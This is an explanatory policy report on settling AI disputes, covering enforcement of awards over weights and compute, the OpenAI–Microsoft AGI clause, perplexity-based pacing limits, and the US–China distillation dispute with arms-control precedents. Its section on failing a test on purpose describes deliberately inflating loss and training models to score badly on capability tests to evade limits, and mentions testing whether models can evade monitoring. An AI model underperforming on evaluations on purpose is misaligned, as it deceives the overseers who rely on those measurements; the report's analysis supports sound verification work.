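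The registrar locks the domain name when a complaint arrives, so the holder cannot transfer it. A panel then normally has 14 days to decide. It can cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant, but it cannot award damages. If the holder loses, it has ten business days to show that it has gone to court. Otherwise the registrar changes the record, and the holder cannot prevent this. Critics object that the complainant chooses which organisation runs the case, which may reward organisations that favour complainants.

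The UK's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, which a government-backed group of lawyers and judges published in 2021, apply the same idea to digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Parties can adopt the rules by including a line of text in a contract or in the asset itself. The tribunal aims to decide within 30 days of its appointment. It can then modify, sign for or cancel the asset, using any key or password it has. The tribunal can transfer a coin without the loser's help if the parties gave it a key beforehand, but otherwise it can only order someone else to act.

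Several organisations could do for AI what the registrar does for a domain name, but each would have a more limited reach.

| Asset in dispute | Who could carry out the decision | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in escrow | Custodians holding enough shares of the key | Any copy made before encryption |
| A model on a cloud service | The cloud company, by deleting the copy or moving it to another account | Copies elsewhere |
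| Published weights | The website that hosts the files | Every copy that people have downloaded |
| Rented computing capacity | The data-centre operator, by reassigning the machines | Nothing, unless the operator is a party and refuses |
| Chips with renewable licences | The licence issuer, by renewing only for the winner | Chips without such licences |

For weights, the closest match is the two-of-three key split described earlier, in which the tribunal or its custodian holds the third share and gives it to the winner when the case ends. This works much better for a backup that nobody has opened than for a model in daily use. A registrar can transfer a name because everyone's computers look it up in the same record, but people can run weights without any such lookup.

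Compute is more like a domain name, because only one customer can use a chip's capacity at a time. But the operator often has a stake in the result. If Anthropic and SpaceX went to arbitration over Colossus, SpaceX would have to carry out any decision against itself. A second keyholder could carry out the decision instead if the chips needed licences, but nobody has built such chips. Any such keyholder would also have to obey its own government. American authorities have seized many .com names through the Virginia company that runs the .com registry, regardless of what the registrar wanted.

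### OpenAI, Microsoft and the meaning of AGI

All these designs assume that the judge knows what to look for. For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies found very hard to define. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed.

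When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license Microsoft only its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, although that decision would benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

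The definition did not specify whether a system had to outperform average workers or the best ones, whether physical work counted, or whether "most" referred to tasks, jobs or wages. It also did not say whether the system had to be cheaper than a person.

Under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The companies could still dispute this seemingly more precise test, because it depends on a forecast of profits. The test also measures earning potential rather than general intelligence. An excellent advertising system might pass, while one that did brilliant science might fail if OpenAI gave it away free.

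In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration it made. This meant OpenAI would no longer judge its own case, but the companies did not publish a definition for the panel to apply. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition and process were unchanged, and two months later they removed the trigger.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
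| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models on other clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the payments stayed at 20 per cent of revenue. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that the payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and others read as the end of the AGI clause.

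### Why dates replaced judgement

The new terms are simpler, as Microsoft (2026) said. They depend on a date, the end of 2030, and on a payment cap, which an accountant can check. Under the old terms, a panel would have had to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, and with billions of dollars at stake, the losing side would have had a strong reason to challenge the decision.

OpenAI and Microsoft had already begun to rely less on the panel in October 2025. A finding that AGI had been reached would no longer have ended Microsoft's licence to models and products, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would have ended in 2030 even without one. If Microsoft had used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft would have faced measurable limits on the computing it could use.

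A made-up example shows why two companies might both prefer a fixed amount to a verdict. Suppose Microsoft expects to receive $30 billion before a panel finds AGI, while OpenAI expects to pay $26 billion because it thinks AGI will come sooner. A fight over the verdict would cost each company $3 billion in legal fees, delay and lost investment. Microsoft would gain by accepting anything above $27 billion, and OpenAI would gain by paying anything below $29 billion, so a fixed payment of $28 billion would benefit both. If their estimates differed by more than $6 billion, the combined cost of a fight, no fixed sum would suit both.

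The actual negotiations covered much more than the clause. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through any cloud company, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that Amazon had already announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute one of its products, and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal. One analyst she quotes thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. Dropping the trigger may have been a small part of a bargain that both companies wanted for other reasons.

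The fixed dates are easy to apply because they don't depend on later events, including the arrival of AGI, but this is also a drawback. The original clause was meant to stop a commercial partner from automatically getting rights to a technology that might transform society. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI in 2027.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

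In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders began arguing for a different threshold, this time for the whole industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits for their models and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Their product is 0.08. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.08, or about 2.3, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 0.84, which they also call the loss.

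Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and linked them to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

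He argues that ordinary tests go out of date as models master them, while loss has remained informative since GPT-2. It also works whether people or AI systems do the research. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared standards. It proposed basing the first threshold on how well people can monitor models.

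Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The table lists the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家).

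| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most.

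Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, attributes this worry to Anthropic's evidence that flawed training tasks helped to cause some recent incidents. A limit intended to make AI safer could therefore lead developers to build it in a riskier way.

### How to fail a test on purpose

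Kaplan's other objection is that developers could very easily make their loss look worse. Pachocki points out that researchers have worked to improve perplexity for years and that it is still a useful measure. But everyone was trying to lower their score in those years, and a limit would give developers near the threshold a reason to raise theirs.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. A less obvious version would give a probability of e<sup>-100</sup> to one token that makes up a thousandth of the test text, which would raise its average loss by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score 0.79 and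 look weaker than the one that made the breakthroughs in mathematics.

An auditor who could read the training code would probably catch this. Other choices are harder to judge. A developer might leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach it later, which would raise the loss on a test made of code. The developer could do this to get around the limit or because it had found a better way to train.

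Even honest developers' scores are hard to compare when their models use different tokenizers. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 900. If its tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.9. If another tokenizer splits it into 1,200 tokens and the total stays the same, the average is 0.75, although the model predicts the document no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this. thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its own curve may not be consistent.

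Different test texts are another obstacle. OpenAI's figures come from its own confidential code, which it would be unlikely to send to Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think an outsider could easily create a shared test set.

Pachocki had conceded several of these weaknesses before Kaplan replied, including the difficulty of comparing developers and the failure to count progress after pretraining. He never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan wants developers to keep sharing loss data, but he would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies.

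Kaplan has the stronger argument about perplexity as the main measure, because his additions would make it harder for developers to evade a limit by moving work to a later stage of training. But a developer could also manipulate a capability score by training a model to do badly on the test. Pachocki's proposal has the advantage of using a single number that existing models already have. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple perplexity limit as a start, though they warn that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them. A developer could therefore gain more by breaking the limit the longer it lasted.

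Nobody has agreed to a limit yet. Pachocki did not suggest a first number or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Larsen and colleagues point out that he did not say who would judge compliance. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. But President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, so it gives no arbitrator power over the companies.

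### Matching the question to the judge

Expert determination suits questions that two competent specialists, following the same instructions, should answer the same way, while arbitration suits questions that also require someone to interpret a contract, hear witnesses or choose a remedy.

| Question | Who could decide it | What the parties must agree on first |
|---|---|---|
| Does this file match the hash from last March? | An expert | Which hash and which file |
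| Are these two models related? | An expert | The test, the threshold and access to both sets of weights |
| Have the payments reached the cap? | An expert | What counts as revenue |
| Did retraining create a model that the licence covers? | An arbitrator, with an expert's report | A contract that defines derived models |
| Was the landlord entitled to suspend the tenant? | An arbitrator, with emergency powers | The grounds for suspension and the penalty for misusing it |
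| Has a developer passed the agreed perplexity limit? | An expert for the score, an arbitrator for alleged manipulation | The text, the unit, the limit and the auditor's access |

Many disputes raise both technical and legal questions. So that each question goes to someone qualified to answer it, the parties can let an expert choose the statistical threshold and decide whether two models are related, and let an arbitrator interpret the licence and decide whether the copying was allowed.

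Arbitrators can apply some vague contract terms. They regularly decide whether a breach was "material" or a price "reasonable", because thousands of earlier cases and ordinary business practice show what those words mean. For disputes about money, JAMS also offers "baseball" arbitration, in which each side proposes a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. An extreme proposal would probably lose, so a landlord and a tenant could use this method to set compensation for a wrongful shutdown without agreeing on a formula.

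Neither method would have helped much with AGI, because there were no earlier cases to consult and the panel could not have compromised between yes and no. The same is true of Musk's condition that SpaceX may reclaim its computers if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and of whether distillation is theft when the companies never agreed on terms. The parties could authorise an arbitrator to decide such questions by a personal sense of fairness, which many countries' laws allow. They would then be relying on the arbitrator's judgment instead of a standard, and few companies would do that with their most valuable asset. An arbitrator who supplied a definition without such permission might exceed the mandate, which would give the loser a ground for resisting the award.

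## What can settle disputes between states that accept no common court?

Arbitrators can decide only what the parties have agreed to let them decide, and rival governments rarely let anyone judge their security policies. In September 2026 the United States accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models, and China rejected the accusation. There is no court, tribunal or inspectorate whose findings both governments would accept. Rival states have handled such disputes by talking in private, exchanging things of value through a third country, and letting inspectors report to a political body.

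### What the United States and China disagree about

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on them. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round the American developers' regional restrictions. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to its scale, the concealment and the breach of the developers' terms of use.

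China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was baseless and that distillation is "a neutral technical method", according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry also called the regional restrictions unfair and said that American companies distil Chinese models. It had already made that countercharge in July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The countercharge is weak where the Chinese developer allows distillation, as DeepSeek does in the licence for its R1 model.

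The two governments seem slightly closer in private. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard and made no concrete commitments, but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft.

| Question | American position | Chinese position | What could settle it |
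|---|---|---|---|
| Did the companies collect American models' answers on a huge scale? | Yes, secretly | The accusation is baseless | Account and payment records |
| Did this produce their recent progress? | It is the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to one official | Moonshot credits changes to its model's architecture | The companies' training data |
| Was it wrong? | It broke the terms of use and may be theft | It is normal practice, and some of the terms are unfair | A rule that both accept |

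Some of the facts are hardly disputed. According to NDTV, Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. But openly published research does not prove a covert campaign, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

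The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. A neutral investigator would have asked about this discrepancy, though it does not refute the accusation.

Better evidence probably exists. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. An outsider could check this claim against Anthropic's records, but would also need the Chinese companies' training data to learn what they did with the answers. Comparing the models' weights would not help, because a distilled model, which is trained on another model's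 answers, has its own weights.

The agencies also advised American developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. This could produce evidence as well as spoil the distillers' training data. A developer could lodge a timestamped hash of the altered answers, and an expert could later check whether the suspect's model repeats them. The alterations would have to be so odd that the model could not have learned them anywhere else.

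Even perfect evidence would not settle the third question. NDTV reports that Chinese developers have themselves asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

### No judge whom both would accept

The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given its own. Both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules require members to protect trade secrets. But its appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks appointments. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States also maintains that trade judges cannot review measures it takes for national security.

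American courts can protect a Chinese company against an American agency, but they cannot make China accept that its companies stole anything. Alibaba sued over its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, and in October an American judge blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

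In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side should warn the other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

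Two days later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If one side suspected the other of breaking this promise, it could raise the matter in the dialogue, but the two governments have not announced a complaints procedure.

### Complaints without a judge: the Standing Consultative Commission

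In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a procedure for handling disputes without a court. They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement that capped missile launchers. They promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to watch the other, and set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss what they saw.

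Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise anything that looked like a breach. The other could then explain, supply information or quietly change its behaviour. The proceedings stayed secret unless both agreed to publish them. The commission had no neutral chairman, took no votes and could not declare either government in breach.

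It worked well in a dispute over a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed that the system's radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during test flights. The treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise build a missile defence disguised as an air defence. When the Americans complained, Soviet officials denied any such test and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars for safety and measurement on test ranges. The suspicious activity stopped soon afterwards. The complaint also led the two sides to agree in 1978 on a more detailed definition of "tested in an ABM mode".

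The commission failed to settle a dispute over a much larger radar. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, because one in the interior could help direct a missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft, a use the treaty allowed.

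Years of talks in the commission changed nothing. The United States made its complaint public and refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was an open violation.

Secrecy probably helped with the SA-5, because Soviet officers could change how they used a radar without admitting anything. Removing a building the size of a stadium could not be done quietly. It took public pressure and something the Soviet Union wanted in return, as well as a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations.

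A similar commission could suit the distillation dispute. American officials could show their Chinese counterparts a list of suspicious accounts without publishing how they found them, and the Chinese government could tell a company to stop without admitting that it had stolen anything. The Americans would then check whether the traffic stopped. But the Soviet Union and the United States had a treaty to interpret, whereas a commission on distillation would first have to negotiate the rule.

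### Exchange through a third country: the Algiers Accords

Iran and the United States had broken off relations and were not talking directly when they made their agreement. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans. Neither government wanted to be the first to give up what it held.

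Algeria carried messages between them and then issued declarations that both accepted. The exchange had three steps:

1. The United States moved $7.955 billion of Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Algeria certified that the 52 Americans had left Iran.
3. Algeria's central bank released the money from the account as agreed.

| Part of the $7.955 billion | What happened to it |
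|---|---|
| $3.667 billion | Repaid loans to Iran from groups of banks |
| $1.418 billion | Stayed in escrow to cover other bank claims that were in dispute |
| $2.870 billion | Went to Iran |

Algeria only had to confirm that the hostages had left, which everyone could see, without having to judge who was right about the revolution or the embassy.

The accords sent the harder questions to a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran and the United States each appoint three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses. American companies with claims against Iran had to give up their lawsuits in American courts and take their claims to the tribunal.

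To make sure winners got paid, the parties put $1 billion of Iran's money into a security account at a Dutch bank. Awards to Americans came out of this account, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The tribunal has awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. The deposit was a much better guarantee than Iran's promise to refill it. Iran let the balance stay below the minimum from late 1992, and although the tribunal ruled in 2000 that this broke the agreement, it could not force Iran to pay.

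A security account could also work for compute. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to keep renting American chips in Malaysia and deposits $500 million with a bank in a third country. If a tribunal found that the developer had passed the chips to a banned customer, the bank would pay a fixed penalty from the deposit. If the balance fell below $250 million, the data centre would suspend the service until the developer refilled the account. Unlike Iran, the developer would therefore face an immediate loss if it failed to pay.

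This would be less useful for stolen weights. Once Algeria released the gold and deposits, it was clear who had them, but a government that returned a copied model through a third country could keep another copy.

### Inspectors who report to a political body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates finding the facts from deciding what to do about them. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find that a country has broken its inspection agreement, the agency's director general tells the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The board asks the country to fix the breach and reports it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

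North Korea was an early test of nuclear inspections. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times and had more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections.

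The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and China abstained. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

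The inspectors had done their job with a few samples and sound chemical analysis, but the Council disagreed about what to do with the result. An AI dispute would be harder still to settle this way, because the United States and China can each veto any Council resolution. Referral to the Council is designed for a strong group of countries dealing with a weaker one, and could help if the United States and China jointly suspected a third country.

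The IAEA's methods might be easier to borrow. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI and discusses three in detail.

| Nuclear tool | Equivalent for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, scientific papers, trade announcements and other public material | A public database of model releases, patents, research and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
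| Voluntary reports that go beyond a country's legal duties | Developers' reports on computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because developers would have to agree |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because someone must have the power to demand it |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. The tool rated easiest relies on information that is already public, but the facts in dispute are mostly in private records. The hardware list would be more useful to a judge, but it requires an organisation that does not exist. Krawec suggests starting with a research programme inside an existing body, such as the AI partnership run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China does not belong to the OECD, so the two governments would need to agree on another way for Chinese researchers to take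 part.

In Krawec's view, the IAEA's main strength is that it compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and with information from other sources. The distillation dispute has mostly produced accusations and denials, and no one can make such a comparison.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

| Precedent | What it relied on | How far AI supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | Rivals of similar strength, satellites that each could use without permission, and written limits | The United States leads in chips; satellites can find large data centres but not distillation; no limits exist |
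| Algiers Accords | Something that each side wanted from the other, and a go-between to hold it | Both sides have something to trade; they have chosen no go-between |
| Nuclear referral | Permanent inspectors, material they could measure, and a council able to act | No inspectors; tools for measuring computing are incomplete; both countries have a veto |

The second condition of the Algiers Accords, a go-between, is harder to meet than the first. American officials decide who may buy advanced NVIDIA chips. China can restrict rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two governments could therefore exchange chip licences for mineral shipments in steps.

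Algeria had little at stake in the money it held. Singapore and Malaysia, two possible hosts for a US–China arrangement, have more at stake. Companies in both countries sell computing to Chinese customers, and the United States has just blacklisted some of them. A host with less to gain from the result would be easier for both sides to trust.

The assets each side holds may also lose value. Iran's frozen deposits stayed valuable until it got them back, but an American offer of chips would be worth much less once Chinese companies had good ones of their own. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best NVIDIA chips they could buy under licence, because China was building up its own supply. The time to trade chips may therefore be short.

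### What proposed AI agreements provide

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into three parts: rules, institutions that enforce them and resolve disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. Their paper covers only the third part, and leaves out legal and political obstacles and proposals that discuss only how to design institutions. Six of the eight proposals they compare let inspectors visit a suspicious site on demand, and four include kill switches. A government could use both tools and still not know who should decide when the evidence is ambiguous.

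In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, went further and published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some kinds of research. A government that suspected another of a violation would first ask it for an explanation, much as governments did in the Standing Consultative Commission. If the answer did not satisfy it, the coalition's technical body would help establish the facts, by inspection if necessary.

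The draft's most useful rule for disputes may be the one described earlier, that unexplained chips must be shut down. It puts the burden of proof on the operator, so the work stops while the two sides argue. Under most laws, the accuser has to prove its case, and the accused can carry on in the meantime. The rule makes sense if the drafters are right that one undetected training run could be disastrous. But innocent operators would also have to stop work when a suspicion was mistaken or malicious.

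The draft also allows protective action against anyone about to build a superintelligence, including force as a last resort. Governments would then have to judge very quickly whether the danger was real. A technical body can report that a cluster is running an undeclared job, but people could still disagree about whether the job would lead to superintelligence or only to a better chatbot.

### Withdrawal, sanctions, supply and force

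When talks fail, a government can leave the agreement. Most arms treaties allow this after a few months' notice. The United States gave six months' notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 and left in June 2002. It left because it wanted to build missile defences, not because of a new Russian breach. Withdrawal punishes the other side only if it valued the agreement, and it ends any inspections at the time each government is likely to want them most.

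Sanctions let a government punish particular companies. The main American tool against Chinese AI developers is the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling controlled American goods to a listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In September Bessent again threatened to list companies whose distillation amounted to theft, WHDH reports.

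The Commerce Department later listed Apex, which is Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips, but described no specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. A company can hardly correct its behaviour if it does not know what it did wrong, or if when it is punished depends on the timing of the next summit.

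Cutting off supply affects companies more directly. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. VOA reports that the next flagship model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) was already late, and that one source thought the rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

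The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anyone's model. A Chinese developer that has never done so may lose its rented chips, and one that stops has no assurance of getting them back. The cutoff could also encourage distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times, as NDTV reports. The American government may still think the rule worthwhile for slowing Chinese AI in general, but that is a different aim from enforcing a standard of conduct.

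China can retaliate by restricting its mineral exports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first. But he said the shift to domestic chips could later make China's industry less vulnerable to chip cutoffs.

Force is the most dangerous way to enforce a decision, and it can destroy the evidence needed to check compliance. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. The attacks badly damaged the plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips but not copies of the model weights stored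 elsewhere, which are much easier to hide than uranium. If the data centre belonged to China or the United States, the attacker would also risk nuclear war.

### When is an agreement worth keeping?

Nobody can compel a powerful state to obey, so many scholars argue that an agreement between rivals lasts only while each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 3 a year to a government. If it cheats, it gets 5 a year until the other side finds out. The agreement then collapses, and the government gets 1 a year afterwards. The government values a gain next year at only a fraction w of the same gain now.

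Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w<sup>2</sup> + …, or 3/(1 − w). If the other side discovers the cheating after a year, cheating is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. A government will therefore cheat if it gives next year's payoff less than half the weight of this year's.

| Situation | Yearly gain before discovery | Yearly gain afterwards | Smallest w at which keeping the agreement pays |
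|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery after one year | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Discovery after two years | 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Discovery after one year, but the cheat keeps a lasting lead | 5 | 4 | None |
| The same, but other countries impose penalties worth 2 a year | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |

Slow detection therefore makes cheating more attractive, which is a reason to invest in verification. The third row is the most worrying for AI. If a year of secret training gave a country a permanent advantage that left it better off after the agreement collapsed than under it, the country would gain by cheating however much it cared about the future, and retaliation by the other party alone would come too late.

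The last row contains the main reply. Other countries may ignore a rival's accusation, since the rival has reasons to exaggerate, but act on a public finding by someone they trust. They could refuse to sell chips to the state that cheated or to buy its AI services. A finding can also help them act at the same time, when each might otherwise wait for the others. In this example, penalties worth 2 a year make the agreement worth keeping again for any government that values next year two-thirds as much as this year.

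History supports this only in part. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after it became a public embarrassment, but no neutral body had ruled on it, and the United States was withholding a treaty the Soviets wanted. The finding against North Korea came from a respected agency, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a bomb thirteen years later. A finding changes a government's calculation only if someone is willing to accept the consequences of acting on it.

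In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that such calculations explain less than people think. They held that states mostly try to keep their treaties, and that breaches often come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity. The SA-5 dispute fits this view well, since private talks and a better definition were enough to settle it. George Downs and two colleagues objected in 1996 that states comply easily when treaties require little of them. A ban on training more powerful AI would require a great deal, so it would probably need both clear wording and real penalties.

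A public finding also matters to parties that have done nothing wrong. A Chinese developer that refuses to distil American models now faces the same restrictions on overseas computing as one that distils them every day, so it gains little by refusing. If a trusted body examined each company's records and published the results, the United States could restore access to chips for the companies the body cleared, which would give the others a reason to stop distilling. The body's investigators would need access to both the American developers' account logs and the Chinese companies' training data.
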